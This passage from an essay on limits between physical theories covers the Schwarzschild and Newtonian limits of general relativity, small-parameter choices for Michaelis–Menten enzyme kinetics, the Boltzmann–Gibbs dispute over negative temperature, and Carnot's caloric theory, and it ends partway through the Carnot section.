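ds² = (λ² − 2/r̃)dt̃² − dr̃²/(λ² − 2/r̃) − r̃²[du² + (sin²(λu)/λ²)dφ²],

and as λ goes to zero it tends to

ds² = −(2/r̃)dt̃² + (r̃/2)dr̃² − r̃²(du² + u²dφ²).

The first two terms have swapped signs, so r̃ is now the time coordinate. This is a spacetime Edward Kasner described in 1921, an empty universe that shrinks in two directions while it stretches in the third (or the reverse, if time runs the other way).

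For the other result, keep t and set x = r − 1/λ⁴ and u = θ/λ⁴. Then 2m/r is 2λ/(1 + λ⁴x), which goes to zero, and the metric tends to

ds² = dt² − dx² − du² − u²dφ².

This is the flat spacetime of special relativity. (Paiva and colleagues print r + 1/λ⁴, which would make r negative. The limit is flat with either sign.)

The coordinates disguise a simple difference. Someone who holds r̃ fixed is following a place at r = r̃m^(1/3), while someone who holds x fixed is following a place near r = m^(4/3). The curvature there is proportional to m/r³, which also measures the tidal effect that pulls nearby falling bodies apart. With lengths in kilometres, it changes like this:

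| m | Horizon, 2m | m/r³ at r = 1 | m/r³ at r = m^(1/3) | m/r³ at r = m^(4/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁸ |

As the mass increases, the curvature at a fixed r grows without bound. Along the Kasner path, which stays deep inside the horizon, the curvature remains constant. Along the flat path it falls toward zero, because the point being followed moves outward faster than the horizon grows.

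The only length in the solution is m, so all Schwarzschild spacetimes have the same shape and differ only in size. "Large m" means large compared with some chosen unit, here a kilometre. Letting m grow is like magnifying one black hole more and more, and the limit depends on which part is magnified.

### Which point is the same point

Geroch explained that a family of spacetimes does not determine which point of one spacetime corresponds to a given point of another. Using the same letter r for a mass of 1 and a mass of 1,000 implicitly chooses a correspondence. The choice matters because a limit compares the metric at corresponding points.

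Geroch made the choice explicit, using much less than a full set of coordinates. His method selects one point in each spacetime of the family and a frame there, which consists of one direction in time and three in space, all of unit length and at right angles. Any nearby point can then be reached by going a given distance in a given direction from the selected point, so matching the frames also matches their surroundings. Geroch showed that a family of frames determines at most one limit. A frame at r = m^(1/3) in each spacetime can give the Kasner limit, and a frame at r = m^(4/3) can give the flat one.

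Bampi and Cianci criticized flat limits of this kind. Their example is the Kerr solution for a rotating mass, in which a parameter a describes the rotation. As a goes to zero in the usual coordinates, the Kerr solution becomes Schwarzschild's. In new coordinates, with x = r − 1/a and θ divided by a, it becomes flat. But the result is also flat if an unrelated parameter replaces a in these two substitutions, so the flatness doesn't come from the rotation going to zero. They call the substitution "a pure technical trick". The same objection applies to Geroch's flat limit, since spacetime looks flat far enough from any isolated mass. It doesn't apply to the Kasner limit, because if m stays fixed and an unrelated parameter replaces λ in that substitution, the coefficient of dt̃² goes to zero, that of dr̃² grows without bound, and the metric has no limit.

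Paiva and colleagues tried to do without coordinates altogether. They described each spacetime by its curvature and by the rates at which the curvature changes, expressed as numbers that no relabelling of points can alter. For the Schwarzschild solution, write k for m/r³. The rate at which k changes with distance (or with time, inside the horizon) is

3k^(4/3) × √|m^(−2/3) − 2k^(1/3)|.

This formula gives the limit of the rate from the limits of m and k. If m goes to infinity and k to zero, spacetime becomes flat. If k instead tends to a function that varies from place to place, the rate tends to 3√2 k^(3/2), and the result is Kasner's universe. In empty space, k cannot be a nonzero constant. If m goes to zero, the rate becomes infinite unless k also goes to zero, so the only regular limit is flat.

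This method replaces a hidden choice of coordinates with a stated choice about curvature, which an observer could in principle measure from tides. The limit still depends on the frame chosen, both its position and its velocity. When Paiva and colleagues let the frames approach the speed of light while k went to zero at a matching rate, they found three more limits for infinite mass, all gravitational plane waves. That makes five regular limits, and they don't claim the list is complete.

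### Ehlers's common framework

Another obstacle to comparing general relativity with Newton's theory is that Newton's theory has no spacetime metric. In 1981, Jürgen Ehlers addressed this by describing both theories with a temporal metric for clock readings, a spatial metric for ruler readings, and a rule for free fall. The number 1/c² connects the two metrics. The framework gives general relativity when this number is positive and the geometric version of Newton's theory that Élie Cartan worked out in the 1920s when it is zero.

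For a single mass M, the temporal metric outside the horizon is

(1 − 2GM/(c²r))dt² − (1/c²)[dr²/(1 − 2GM/(c²r)) + r²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²)].

As 1/c² goes to zero with G, M and the coordinates fixed, only dt² remains, which is Newton's time, common to all observers. The spatial metric becomes that of ordinary flat space. A body released from rest accelerates towards the mass at

(GM/r²)(1 − 2GM/(c²r)),

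which becomes Newton's GM/r². At the Earth's surface the correction is about 1.4 parts in a billion.

Whether gravity disappears as c goes to infinity depends on how durations in one spacetime are matched to durations in the next. If M stays fixed, m = GM/c² goes to zero, and by the argument from curvature the only regular limit is flat spacetime, without gravity. In units where c = 1, the acceleration is m/r², which also goes to zero. But Ehlers's temporal metric measures time in seconds, and in those units the acceleration is c²m/r², which stays at GM/r², so Newton's law survives in his framework.

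Dautcourt (1998) describes this limit as an opening of the light cones, the surfaces that separate the events a light signal can reach from those it can't. In the limit they flatten into surfaces of equal time. He calls the limit singular because the result is no longer an ordinary curved spacetime. This picture also led him to consider an opposite limit of Einstein's theory, in which the cones shrink to lines.

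### Fletcher on what counts as close

Ehlers's framework puts both theories in one collection but doesn't define when two members are close together. The philosopher Samuel Fletcher, building on Ehlers's work, argued in 2019 that there is no single correct standard. Each standard of closeness corresponds to a class of observables that the limit has to reproduce, and a stricter standard covers more of them.

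A metric can differ from a smooth one by a ripple, ε sin(x/ε), where ε is small and x is a distance in suitable units. Clock readings depend on the metric itself, so the ripple changes them by at most about ε, and this difference vanishes as ε goes to zero. Free fall depends on the metric's slope, to which the ripple adds cos(x/ε). The size of that term does not shrink with ε, so free fall still differs between the two spacetimes. Tidal effects depend on how the slope changes, and there the ripple contributes up to 1/ε, so the tidal difference grows without bound.

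Whether one theory is a limit of another also depends on the region and the length of time over which their predictions are compared. Over a human lifetime, the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the advance of Mercury's perihelion are a small correction to Newton's prediction. If the rate stayed constant, the two theories would place the perihelion on opposite sides of the Sun after about 1.5 million years. A smaller value of 1/c² would postpone this disagreement but not prevent it. Newton's theory is therefore a limit of Einstein's over any fixed period, however long, but not over all time.

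## Enzyme reactions and the choice of the small ratio

Physicists agree that V/c is the small parameter for slow electromagnetism, although different limit paths lead to different laws. Biochemists have proposed several small parameters for the Michaelis–Menten law, which describes how fast an enzyme uses up its substrate, the substance it acts on. Laboratories have relied on this law for over a century, yet it can appear valid for an experiment by one parameter and invalid for the same experiment by another.

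### From the rate equations to the law

A molecule of enzyme E binds a molecule of substrate S to form a complex C. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product P and frees the enzyme:

E + S ⇌ C → E + P

The rate constants are k₁ for binding, k₋₁ for falling apart and k₂ for releasing the product. Let s be the concentration of free substrate, c that of the complex, and e₀ that of all the enzyme, free or bound. Then

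- ds/dt = −k₁(e₀ − c)s + k₋₁c
- dc/dt = k₁(e₀ − c)s − (k₋₁ + k₂)c

with s = s₀ and c = 0 at the start. The complex builds up quickly and then changes slowly. Setting dc/dt to zero gives c = e₀s/(K + s), where K = (k₋₁ + k₂)/k₁ is the Michaelis constant. Adding the two equations then leaves ds/dt = −k₂c, so

ds/dt = −Vs/(K + s), with V = k₂e₀.

But dc/dt can't be exactly zero, because the complex has to disappear as the substrate runs out. To see what the step neglects, measure s in units of s₀, c in units of e₀ and time in units of 1/(k₁e₀). With x = s/s₀ and y = c/e₀, the second equation becomes

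(e₀/s₀) dy/dτ = x − (x + K/s₀)y.

If e₀/s₀ is zero, the left side is zero and the law follows. Mathematicians call this a singular perturbation because the small ratio multiplies a derivative, so setting it to zero turns a differential equation into an algebraic one. Briggs and Haldane used e₀/s₀ before Heineken, Tsuchiya and Aris gave the argument a firm mathematical basis in 1967. Roussel (2019) calls the 1967 paper a cornerstone of mathematical biochemistry.

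### Three ratios and two experiments

In 1989 Segel and Slemrod replaced e₀/s₀ with e₀/(K + s₀). *Extending the Quasi-Steady State Approximation by Changing Variables* (Borghans, De Boer and Segel, 1996) explains why. The complex builds up in about 1/[k₁(K + s₀)], while free substrate disappears at a rate of at most k₁e₀s₀. The fraction of substrate lost before the law applies is therefore at most about e₀/(K + s₀), and this fraction must be small if the law is to start from s₀.

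With e₀ = s₀ = 1, k₁ = 1 and k₋₁ = k₂ = 50, K is 100. The older ratio is 1, which is too large for the law to apply, but the newer one is about 0.01, which is small enough. After one unit of time, the remaining substrate is 0.607 according to the full equations and 0.609 according to the law. The two never differ by more than about 0.5% of s₀. Although there is as much enzyme as substrate, binding is so weak that only about 1% of the enzyme is ever in the complex.

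Reich and Sel'kov proposed a third ratio, e₀/K. It agrees with Segel and Slemrod's here, but not in a second experiment with the same rate constants, e₀ = 100 and s₀ = 10,000:

| | e₀ = 1, s₀ = 1 | e₀ = 100, s₀ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| e₀/s₀ | 1 | 0.01 |
| e₀/(K + s₀) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| e₀/K | 0.01 | 1 |
| Rate at which the last substrate decays, full equations | 0.4975 | 29.3 |
| The same rate by the law | 0.5 | 50 |

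In the second experiment, the law's error is only about 1% of the initial substrate, since the enzyme can't bind more than 100 of the 10,000 units. But when the substrate has nearly run out, the law predicts that the rest will disappear 71% too fast. Whether the law passes the test depends on how much of the reaction one compares and how much error one allows.

Eilertsen, Schnell and Walcher (2023), in *Rigorous estimates for the quasi-steady state approximation of the Michaelis-Menten reaction mechanism*, warn that Segel and Slemrod's ratio goes to zero as s₀ goes to infinity, even though the law is incorrect in that limit. Their proofs instead let e₀ go to zero while the other constants stay fixed. All three ratios then shrink in proportion, so choosing between them is a matter of convenience. With ε = e₀/(K + s₀), they prove that the law's error, as a fraction of s₀, is of order ε if the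 law is started from s₀ at time zero. Experimenters often start the law after the build-up and assume that no substrate has gone by then. The error is then of order ε log(1/ε), where the logarithm is 4.6 for ε = 0.01.

An error of order ε can still be many times ε. One of the explicit bounds that Eilertsen and colleagues prove, for the slow phase with its starting point known exactly, is s₀ multiplied by

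(e₀/K) × (K + s₀)(k₋₁/k₁ + s₀)/K².

For the first experiment this is 0.5% of s₀. For the second it is about 10,000 times s₀, which guarantees nothing.

A small e₀/K doesn't make the Michaelis–Menten law the best simple law, either. Srivastava, Eilertsen and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy versus Predominance*, compare it with a rival that applies when the complex releases product slowly:

ds/dt = −k₂e₀s(L + s)/[Le₀ + (L + s)²], where L = k₋₁/k₁.

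If e₀ = s₀ = 1 and K = 100 as before, but k₋₁ is 99.9 and k₂ is 0.1, the three ratios stay the same. The last of the substrate now decays at a rate of 0.000990 by the full equations, 0.000991 by the rival law and 0.001 by the Michaelis–Menten law, so the rival is about ten times closer to the full equations. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the Michaelis–Menten law is the most accurate of these laws only if e₀ is also small compared with k₂/k₁. The ratio of e₀ to k₂/k₁ is 10 here, but was 0.02 in the original version of the experiment.

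Even the condition e₀/K → 0 does not determine the limiting equations, because they also depend on which parameter changes. If e₀ shrinks and the rate constants stay fixed, the limit is the Michaelis–Menten law. If k₁ shrinks, K grows and the law reduces to −Vs/K, so the rate is proportional to s. If k₋₁ grows without bound, the complexes break back into enzyme and substrate before they can form product, and no reaction takes place in the limiting equations.

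### Free substrate or total substrate

So far, "substrate concentration" has meant the concentration of free substrate. In *Modeling Networks of Coupled Enzymatic Reactions Using the Total Quasi-Steady State Approximation*, Ciliberto, Capuani and Tyson (2007) point out that this suits metabolism, where the substrate usually far exceeds the enzyme. In networks of interacting proteins, enzyme and substrate are both proteins at similar concentrations, so much of the substrate may be bound to the enzyme.

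Borghans and colleagues changed the entry to total substrate, u = s + c. Binding uses up free substrate but leaves u unchanged, and only the release of product reduces it:

- du/dt = −k₂c
- dc/dt = k₁[(e₀ − c)(u − c) − Kc]

Setting dc/dt to zero now gives a quadratic equation, whose physical solution is

c = ½[(e₀ + K + u) − √((e₀ + K + u)² − 4e₀u)].

This is the total quasi-steady-state approximation. A simpler formula, c ≈ e₀u/(e₀ + K + u), is often close enough, and it turns the equation for u into the Michaelis–Menten law with K + e₀ in place of K. Using u is also practical because free substrate, complex and product add up to s₀, so measuring the product gives u without having to measure how much substrate is bound.

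The condition for the new law is that k₂e₀/[k₁(e₀ + K + s₀)²] be small. Because k₂/k₁ is never larger than K, this ratio never exceeds ¼, and Borghans and colleagues expect the approximation to be at least roughly valid everywhere. They tested it numerically with k₁ = 10, k₋₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0.1, for slow and fast release of product. The two conditions give these values:

| k₂ | e₀ | Ratio for free substrate | Ratio for total substrate |
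|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 480 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 100 | 83 | 0.01 |

With slow release, the total-substrate version stayed accurate even at e₀ = 100, where free substrate drops sharply almost at once. With fast release, its accuracy fell at e₀ = 1 and recovered at e₀ = 100. With fast release at e₀ = 1, the last of the substrate decays at a rate of 7.3, while the total-substrate law gives 4.8 and the free-substrate law gives 9.1.

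Eilertsen, Schnell and Walcher, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the total quasi-steady state approximation, and its limitations*, name a small s₀/K as the crucial criterion for the total-substrate version. But a small ratio can't be enough to make the rate accurate, because s₀/K is only 0.09 in this bad case, and reducing s₀ further wouldn't remove the discrepancy between 4.8 and 7.3.

### Searching for every small parameter

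Researchers found most of these ratios by rescaling the equations or comparing estimated times, and Srivastava and colleagues call such methods unreliable. A systematic search starts from the rate equations and looks for values of the constants that produce a curve or surface of stationary states instead of isolated ones. Nearby states must also approach or leave that curve or surface exponentially fast. These are Tikhonov–Fenichel parameter values, named after two mathematicians whose theorems guarantee a reduced law when the constants are close to such values. In 2015, Goeke, Walcher and Zerz published a method for finding them.

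For the enzyme reaction, one can try setting each constant to zero:

- If e₀ = 0, every state with c = 0 is stationary, whatever s is. This leads to the Michaelis–Menten law.
- If k₁ = 0, the same states are stationary, and the law with rate −Vs/K follows.
- If k₂ = 0, binding and falling apart balance along the curve c = e₀s/(L + s). This leads to the slow-release rival.
- If only k₋₁ = 0, the single stationary state is the one with no substrate and no complex, so there is no reduced law to find.

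The initial concentration s₀ is missing from this list because it does not occur in the rate equations. A large s₀ therefore cannot justify the law by itself, even though it makes two of the three ratios small.

The search yields a limit path, but an experimenter still needs a dimensionless ratio to judge how near the limit is. *Natural parameter conditions for singular perturbations of chemical and biochemical reaction networks* (2022) calculates the sum and product of the fast and slow rates along the stationary curve. If the product is small compared with the square of the sum, one process is much faster than the other. The calculation should cover the whole range from s = 0 to s₀ because, according to *Hunting ε* (2021), a ratio taken at a single stationary state can oversimplify. The 2022 paper also finds that a commonly used law for slow release omits a term in e₀ from its denominator,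 although nothing on the slow-release path makes e₀ small.

More recent work extends the search to larger networks and to the choice of variables. *Coordinate-independent model reductions of chemical reaction networks* (2025) approximates the slow motion by a power series in the small parameter, which can be carried beyond the first term. *Lumping of reaction networks* (2026) looks for combinations of concentrations that can replace the individual concentrations. In one example with six variables, two combinations never change, and a third stops changing when two rate constants are zero. If those constants are small, the third combination changes slowly and follows its own equation.

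The simple enzyme reaction also has such a combination, the total substrate s + c. It stays constant when k₂ is zero, so it is the natural slow variable as k₂ goes to zero. As e₀ goes to zero, c does too, and the two entries for "substrate concentration", s and s + c, coincide. The choice between them matters only away from that limit, as in real experiments.

### Wrong constants from a good fit

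Laboratories often estimate V and K by recording the product over time and fitting the Michaelis–Menten law to the curve. *Misuse of the Michaelis–Menten rate law for protein interaction networks* describes a test of this method on curves simulated from the full equations with known rate constants. Both the free-substrate and total-substrate models recovered these constants when there was little enzyme, but only the total-substrate model did when there was a lot. The fits started from the true values, so the errors came from the model, not a poor initial guess.

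The Michaelis–Menten law may fit closely even when the wrong quantity is used as the substrate concentration. In the table's case with k₂ = 0.1 and e₀ = 1, K is 0.11, V is 0.1 and the total-substrate formula is accurate. Suppose an experimenter subtracts the product from s₀, calls the remainder "substrate concentration" and fits the Michaelis–Menten law. With V = 0.928 and K = 10.3, the law matches the total-substrate formula to within 0.02% from s₀ down to zero, but the fitted V is about nine times the true value and the fitted K is more than ninety times the true value.

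Noise would make V and K even harder to estimate, because the rate in this experiment is almost proportional to the remaining substrate, so many other pairs of values would fit nearly as well. The same problem can occur within the law's range of validity. Choi, Rempala and Kim (2017), in *Beyond the Michaelis-Menten equation*, warn that even a large excess of substrate over enzyme does not guarantee that the data determine the constants. They propose a Bayesian estimation method based on the total-substrate equation.

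Eilertsen and colleagues suggest checking for consistency by fitting the law on the assumption that e₀/(K + s₀) is small, then calculating that ratio from the fitted K. In this example the check gives 1/(10.3 + 0.1), or 0.096, just inside the limit of 0.1 that Borghans and colleagues used to map where the law is valid. The true ratio is 4.8, so the law appears to be within its range only because the fitted K is wrong. Repeating the experiment with twice as much enzyme would expose the error, because the fitted K would rise from about 10 to about 39, whereas the real K does not depend on the amount of enzyme.

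## Which microscopic quantity is temperature

Physicists' two candidates for temperature converge when a gas contains many atoms, as free and total substrate do when there is very little enzyme. In a collection of magnetic nuclei, however, the two can differ however many nuclei there are, with one negative and the other positive.

Nagel's entry matched temperature to the mean kinetic energy of molecules, but not everything that has a temperature fits that match. Many atomic nuclei act as small magnets, called spins, and their energy in a magnetic field is not energy of motion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Sklar argued in 1993 that temperature takes different physical forms in different systems and that this is a problem for Nagel's account of reduction. Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature*,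 think philosophers picked the wrong bridge law. They prefer Ludwig Boltzmann's formula S = k ln W, which matches entropy S to a number of microscopic states W (k is now Boltzmann's constant). Temperature then follows from entropy. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, considers this better than the kinetic definition because it explains that definition and also applies where kinetic theory does not.

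### States at an energy and states up to it

A microscopic state is one detailed arrangement of all the particles in a system. Whichever way we count states, the temperature comes from the slope of the entropy, 1/T = dS/dE, with the volume and other external conditions held fixed. There are two main ways to count:

- Boltzmann's entropy is k ln W(E), where W is the number of states in a narrow band of fixed width at energy E.
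- Gibbs's entropy is k ln Σ(E), where Σ is the number of all states with energies up to E.

For an ideal gas of N atoms, the energy is a sum of 3N squared momentum components. The states up to energy E therefore fill a ball in 3N dimensions whose radius grows as √E, and Σ is proportional to VᴺE^(3N/2), where V is the volume. W is proportional to the slope of Σ, so its power of E is lower by one. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

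kT = 2E/(3N − 2) for Boltzmann's entropy and kT = 2E/(3N) for Gibbs's.

In multiples of the average energy per atom, E/N, the values are:

| Atoms | kT, Boltzmann | kT, Gibbs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.667 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.671 | 0.667 | 1.007 |

Gibbs's temperature matches Nagel's entry exactly, even for one atom. It also gives the correct pressure. Thermodynamics requires the pressure to equal T multiplied by the rate at which entropy changes with volume. Both entropies give NkT/V for this product. Gibbs's temperature makes it 2E/(3V), the average pressure that the bouncing atoms exert, while Boltzmann's makes the pressure of a single atom three times the correct value.

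The error can be worse. *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (Dunkel and Hilbert, 2013) considers one particle moving back and forth along a line between two walls. Boltzmann's entropy gives it a temperature of −2E/k and a pressure of the right size but the wrong sign, as if the particle pulled the walls inwards.

### Spins with more than half excited

If gases were the only case, a physicist could ignore the difference, since a thimbleful of air contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules. Spins are different because their energy has an upper limit. Suppose each of N spins has energy 0 or ε, and n of them are excited. The number of ways to choose those n is W = N!/[n!(N − n)!], which rises until half the spins are excited and then falls. With all of them excited, there is only one arrangement left. Past the halfway point, Boltzmann's entropy falls as energy goes in, so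 its temperature is negative. For large N,

1/T = (k/ε) ln[(N − n)/n].

Σ never falls, because it includes every state of lower energy, so Gibbs's temperature stays positive. With 60% of the spins excited, and the slope taken between the two neighbouring energies, the temperatures are:

| Spins | kT/ε, Boltzmann | kT/ε, Gibbs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.7 | 4.8 |
| 100 | −2.5 | 109 |
| 1,000 | −2.5 | 26 billion |

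When more than half the spins are excited, Boltzmann's temperature converges as the system grows, while Gibbs's grows exponentially, as Frenkel and Warren (2014) show in general in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures*. With 40% of 1,000 spins excited, Boltzmann's temperature is 2.47 and Gibbs's is 2.42, and the gap closes as N increases. Taking N to infinity with the excited fraction fixed therefore removes the need to choose between the two definitions when that fraction is below one half, but not when it is above.

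A negative temperature in this sense is hotter than any positive one. Energy flows in the direction that increases the total number of arrangements, from the body with the lower 1/T to the body with the higher 1/T. When more than half the spins are excited, their 1/T is negative, so they give up energy to anything at a positive temperature.

### The two experiments

Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced such a state in 1951, as Baldovin and colleagues describe. They placed a lithium fluoride crystal in a strong magnetic field. The crystal's nuclear spins interact with one another in about a hundred-thousandth of a second but take minutes to exchange energy with the rest of the crystal, so for a while they have a temperature of their own. Purcell and Pound reversed the field faster than the spins could follow, which left most spins pointing in what was now the high-energy direction instead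 of the low-energy one. This changed the sign of the spins' energy and, on Boltzmann's definition, of their temperature. The state lasted several minutes.

Simon Braun and colleagues extended this to moving atoms in 2013. They held potassium atoms in a lattice made of laser light, which puts an upper limit on the atoms' kinetic energy, and then reversed the signs of both the trapping potential and the forces between the atoms. They then released the cloud and measured the atoms' momenta from how it spread. Most atoms had kinetic energies near the upper limit. The distribution fitted the standard formula with a negative temperature and lasted for hundreds of milliseconds.

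Dunkel and Hilbert did not dispute these measurements but argued that the experimenters had measured the wrong quantity. In a large isolated system, the chance of finding a particle in a level of energy e is roughly proportional to exp(−e/kT), and a short calculation shows that the T in this formula is Boltzmann's. Fitting the formula to a cloud of atoms therefore gives Boltzmann's temperature, whether or not that is the absolute temperature. They concluded that the absolute temperature is Gibbs's instead, and so is never negative. *Nature Physics* published a version of their argument in 2014, and many replies followed. *On the dispute between Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy* (2016) cites ten papers in support of each side, with one paper on both lists.

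### What each side holds fixed

Dunkel and Hilbert require any definition of temperature to satisfy the exact relations of thermodynamics in a system of any size. For volume, field or any other external condition, the average force associated with a change in that condition must equal T multiplied by the slope of the entropy with respect to it. They see no reason to trust a definition that fails for one particle in a box. Frenkel and Warren answer that Gibbs thought it unreasonable to expect thermodynamics to apply to systems with only a few degrees of freedom. They also prove that Boltzmann's entropy satisfies the same relations when the system is large.

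Frenkel and Warren require two bodies in thermal equilibrium to have the same temperature. Suppose two bodies can exchange energy while their total, E₁ + E₂, stays fixed. The number of joint states, W₁(E₁)W₂(E₂), is largest where ln W has the same slope for both bodies, so their Boltzmann temperatures are equal there. Gibbs's temperature fails this test badly for inverted spins. By his definition, the 100 spins in the table have kT = 109ε, and so does a large volume of gas whose atoms have a mean kinetic energy of 163ε. The two should therefore be in equilibrium, but the spins would pass energy to the gas until just under half the spins were excited.

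For small gases, the equilibrium test doesn't favor one definition of temperature as clearly as Frenkel and Warren argue. When a single atom shares energy with a pair of atoms, the most probable division gives the single atom 20% of the energy, and the Boltzmann temperatures are equal at that division. But the single atom's average share is a third, and that is where the Gibbs temperatures are equal. In large gases, the average and most probable divisions coincide.

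The exact relations are a weak test. Baldovin and colleagues explain that any smooth function of Σ satisfies them, not only its logarithm, because T changes along with S and their product does not. The ideal gas is needed to single out the logarithm. *Comment on "Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures"* (2014), by the cold-atom experimenters, gives a more striking example. It reverses Gibbs's definition by counting the states above E instead of those below. The resulting temperature is always negative, and Frenkel and Warren note that this entropy also meets Dunkel and Hilbert's criterion. For 1,000 spins with 60% excited, it gives a temperature of about −2.4ε/k, close to Boltzmann's value. The criterion therefore can't show that temperature is always positive, since it also accepts a temperature that is always negative.

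For the spins, the exact relations don't count against the Boltzmann entropy. When the field strengthens slowly, ε increases and the number of excited spins, n, stays the same, so all the added energy is work and the entropy should not change. Any entropy that depends only on n meets this requirement. Poulter (2015), in *In defence of negative temperature*, likewise maintains that both entropies must obey the same consistency relation.

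Boltzmann's temperature also correctly predicts a quantity that was not used to find it. Frenkel and Warren consider spins with three levels, at energies 0, ε₁ and ε₂. The ratio of the population at ε₁ to the population at 0 gives the temperature, which then gives the ratio of the population at ε₂ to the population at 0. If ε₂ is twice ε₁ and the first ratio is 1.5, the second should be 1.5², or 2.25. The same rule applies at positive and negative temperatures. Gibbs's temperature is of little use for this prediction because, for inverted spins, it depends on the size of the sample as well as on these ratios.

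In an older experiment, Anatole Abragam and Warren Proctor brought two equal sets of spins into contact, one with half its spins excited and the other with all of them excited, and the sets ended up sharing the energy equally. According to Baldovin and colleagues, Douglas Abraham and Oliver Penrose showed that Boltzmann's entropy predicts this and Gibbs's does not. With 100 spins in each set, the equal division has about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as many joint states as the starting one. The sum of the two Gibbs entropies rises by only 0.6k between the same two divisions, which is too little to explain why the energy settles at the equal one. Dunkel and Hilbert could still predict the equal division by counting the joint states directly, but that prediction would not use their entropy or temperature.

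Heat engines were another point of contention. The textbook efficiency of an ideal engine is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the hot reservoir and T₂ that of the cold one. With the hot reservoir at −300 kelvin and the cold one at +300, the efficiency is 2, which looks like free energy. Dunkel and Hilbert call such uses of the formula misleading. By Frenkel and Warren's account of the energy, the engine draws heat from both reservoirs, but the formula counts only the heat from the hot one. Counting both gives an efficiency of 1, and preparing the negative-temperature reservoir takes more work than the engine gives back.

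Some physicists also object that inverted states are not in true equilibrium, since contact with ordinary matter eventually destroys them. Baldovin and colleagues reply that this depends on the definition of equilibrium and doesn't stop statistical mechanics from describing the states correctly. In 2021 they considered the debate still open. They use Boltzmann's temperature but call the choice "a matter of taste", though they see a practical advantage in Boltzmann's because it changes sign where the behaviour changes. That seems to overrate Gibbs's temperature for large systems, where it does not indicate which way heat will flow. For a few isolated particles, Gibbs's is the better choice for getting forces and pressures right.

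### Helmholtz's single oscillator

The strongest precedent for demanding exact relations in small systems is older than this dispute. Hermann von Helmholtz proved in 1884, as *Thermostated Hamiltonian dynamics with log-oscillators* (2013) recounts, that a single particle can obey the thermodynamic relation between heat, work and entropy. Campisi and Kobe (2009), in *Derivation of Boltzmann Principle*, give a modern version. A particle moves back and forth in a U-shaped potential that an experimenter can adjust, such as a pendulum with a string of variable length. The dictionary has two main entries:

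- Temperature is twice the particle's mean kinetic energy, divided by k.
- Entropy is k times the logarithm of the action, which is the area the particle's path encloses on a graph of momentum against position.

Heat is the energy the particle gains beyond the work done by adjusting the potential. By Helmholtz's theorem, this heat divided by the temperature equals the change in entropy for any small, slow change.

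For the weight on a spring, half the energy E is kinetic on average, so kT = E. The path is an ellipse of area 2πE/ω, where ω is again the angular frequency, and the entropy is k ln(2πE/ω). Stiffening the spring slowly by dω does work (E/ω)dω. The heat is therefore dE − (E/ω)dω, and dividing by T gives k(dE/E − dω/ω), which is the change in entropy. If the experimenter only stiffens the spring, E rises in proportion to ω and the entropy stays constant, as it should when no heat flows.

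These are Gibbs's temperature and entropy for one particle. Boltzmann's definitions give an infinite temperature at every energy, because the number of states in an energy band of fixed width does not depend on where the band lies.

Yet the theorem holds for every U-shaped potential, so passing this test can't distinguish a warm body from a swinging pendulum. The oscillator serves as a negative control, and it passes. The relation also doesn't establish that temperature is kinetic energy. Suppose we match entropy to the action itself, 2πE/ω, and temperature to the frequency, ω/2π. The temperature times the change in entropy is again dE − (E/ω)dω, so the relation still holds, even though the oscillator's "temperature" would never rise however much energy it absorbed.

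Boltzmann wanted to extend Helmholtz's result to real bodies. His paper, translated as *On the Properties of Monocyclic Systems, and others related to them* (2019), includes a case where dividing heat by kinetic energy no longer works. Campisi and Kobe set out the extension to many particles, which needs the ergodic hypothesis. This hypothesis assumes that an isolated system spends equal time in equal parts of the states open to it. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) finds "severe limitations" in this approach, because defining temperature through kinetic energy doesn't suit systems such as inverted spins.

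The second law of thermodynamics also requires that the entropy of a thermally isolated body never fall, even in a sudden change. A single oscillator does not always meet this requirement. Suppose the experimenter abruptly stiffens the spring, so that ω jumps from 2 to 3 radians per second. If the change comes at the end of a swing, where all the energy is potential, the energy rises by a factor of 2.25 and the action by a factor of 1.5, so the entropy rises by 0.41k. If it comes as the weight passes through the middle, where all the energy is kinetic, the energy stays the same and the action falls by a third, so the entropy falls by 0.41k. Averaged over all moments of the swing, the entropy rises by 0.04k, which agrees with Campisi and Kobe's statement that this part of the second law holds only on average.

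## Carnot's caloric read as heat and as entropy

For Helmholtz's oscillator, heat divided by temperature gives the change in entropy. Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, published his theory of heat engines in 1824, four decades before physicists had the word "entropy". He explained an engine's work by the movement of caloric, a weightless, indestructible fluid that could not be created and was supposed to make bodies hot. Physicists gave up caloric around 1850, but some have since argued that Carnot was largely right if "caloric" means entropy rather than heat. This reading changes one entry in the dictionary after the answer is known. With the new entry, the theory is exactly right about an ideal engine but wrong about mixing hot and cold water, which it got right with the old entry.

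### The engine of 1824

Carnot wanted to know what limits the work an engine can get from its fuel, and whether air or alcohol would do better than steam. His was the only theory of heat before thermodynamics to relate heat to work, according to de Oliveira (2025), in *Reflections of Sadi Carnot*. His ideal engine takes a gas through four steps:

1. The gas expands slowly in contact with a hot body and absorbs caloric at a constant temperature.
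2. It expands further without contact and cools to the temperature of a cold body.
3. An outside force compresses it in contact with the cold body, and it gives up caloric.
4. Further compression without contact returns it to its original volume and temperature.

The gas exerts more pressure when it expands hot than when it is compressed cold, so each cycle yields net work. The engine has no friction, and caloric never passes directly between bodies at noticeably different temperatures, so every step is reversible.

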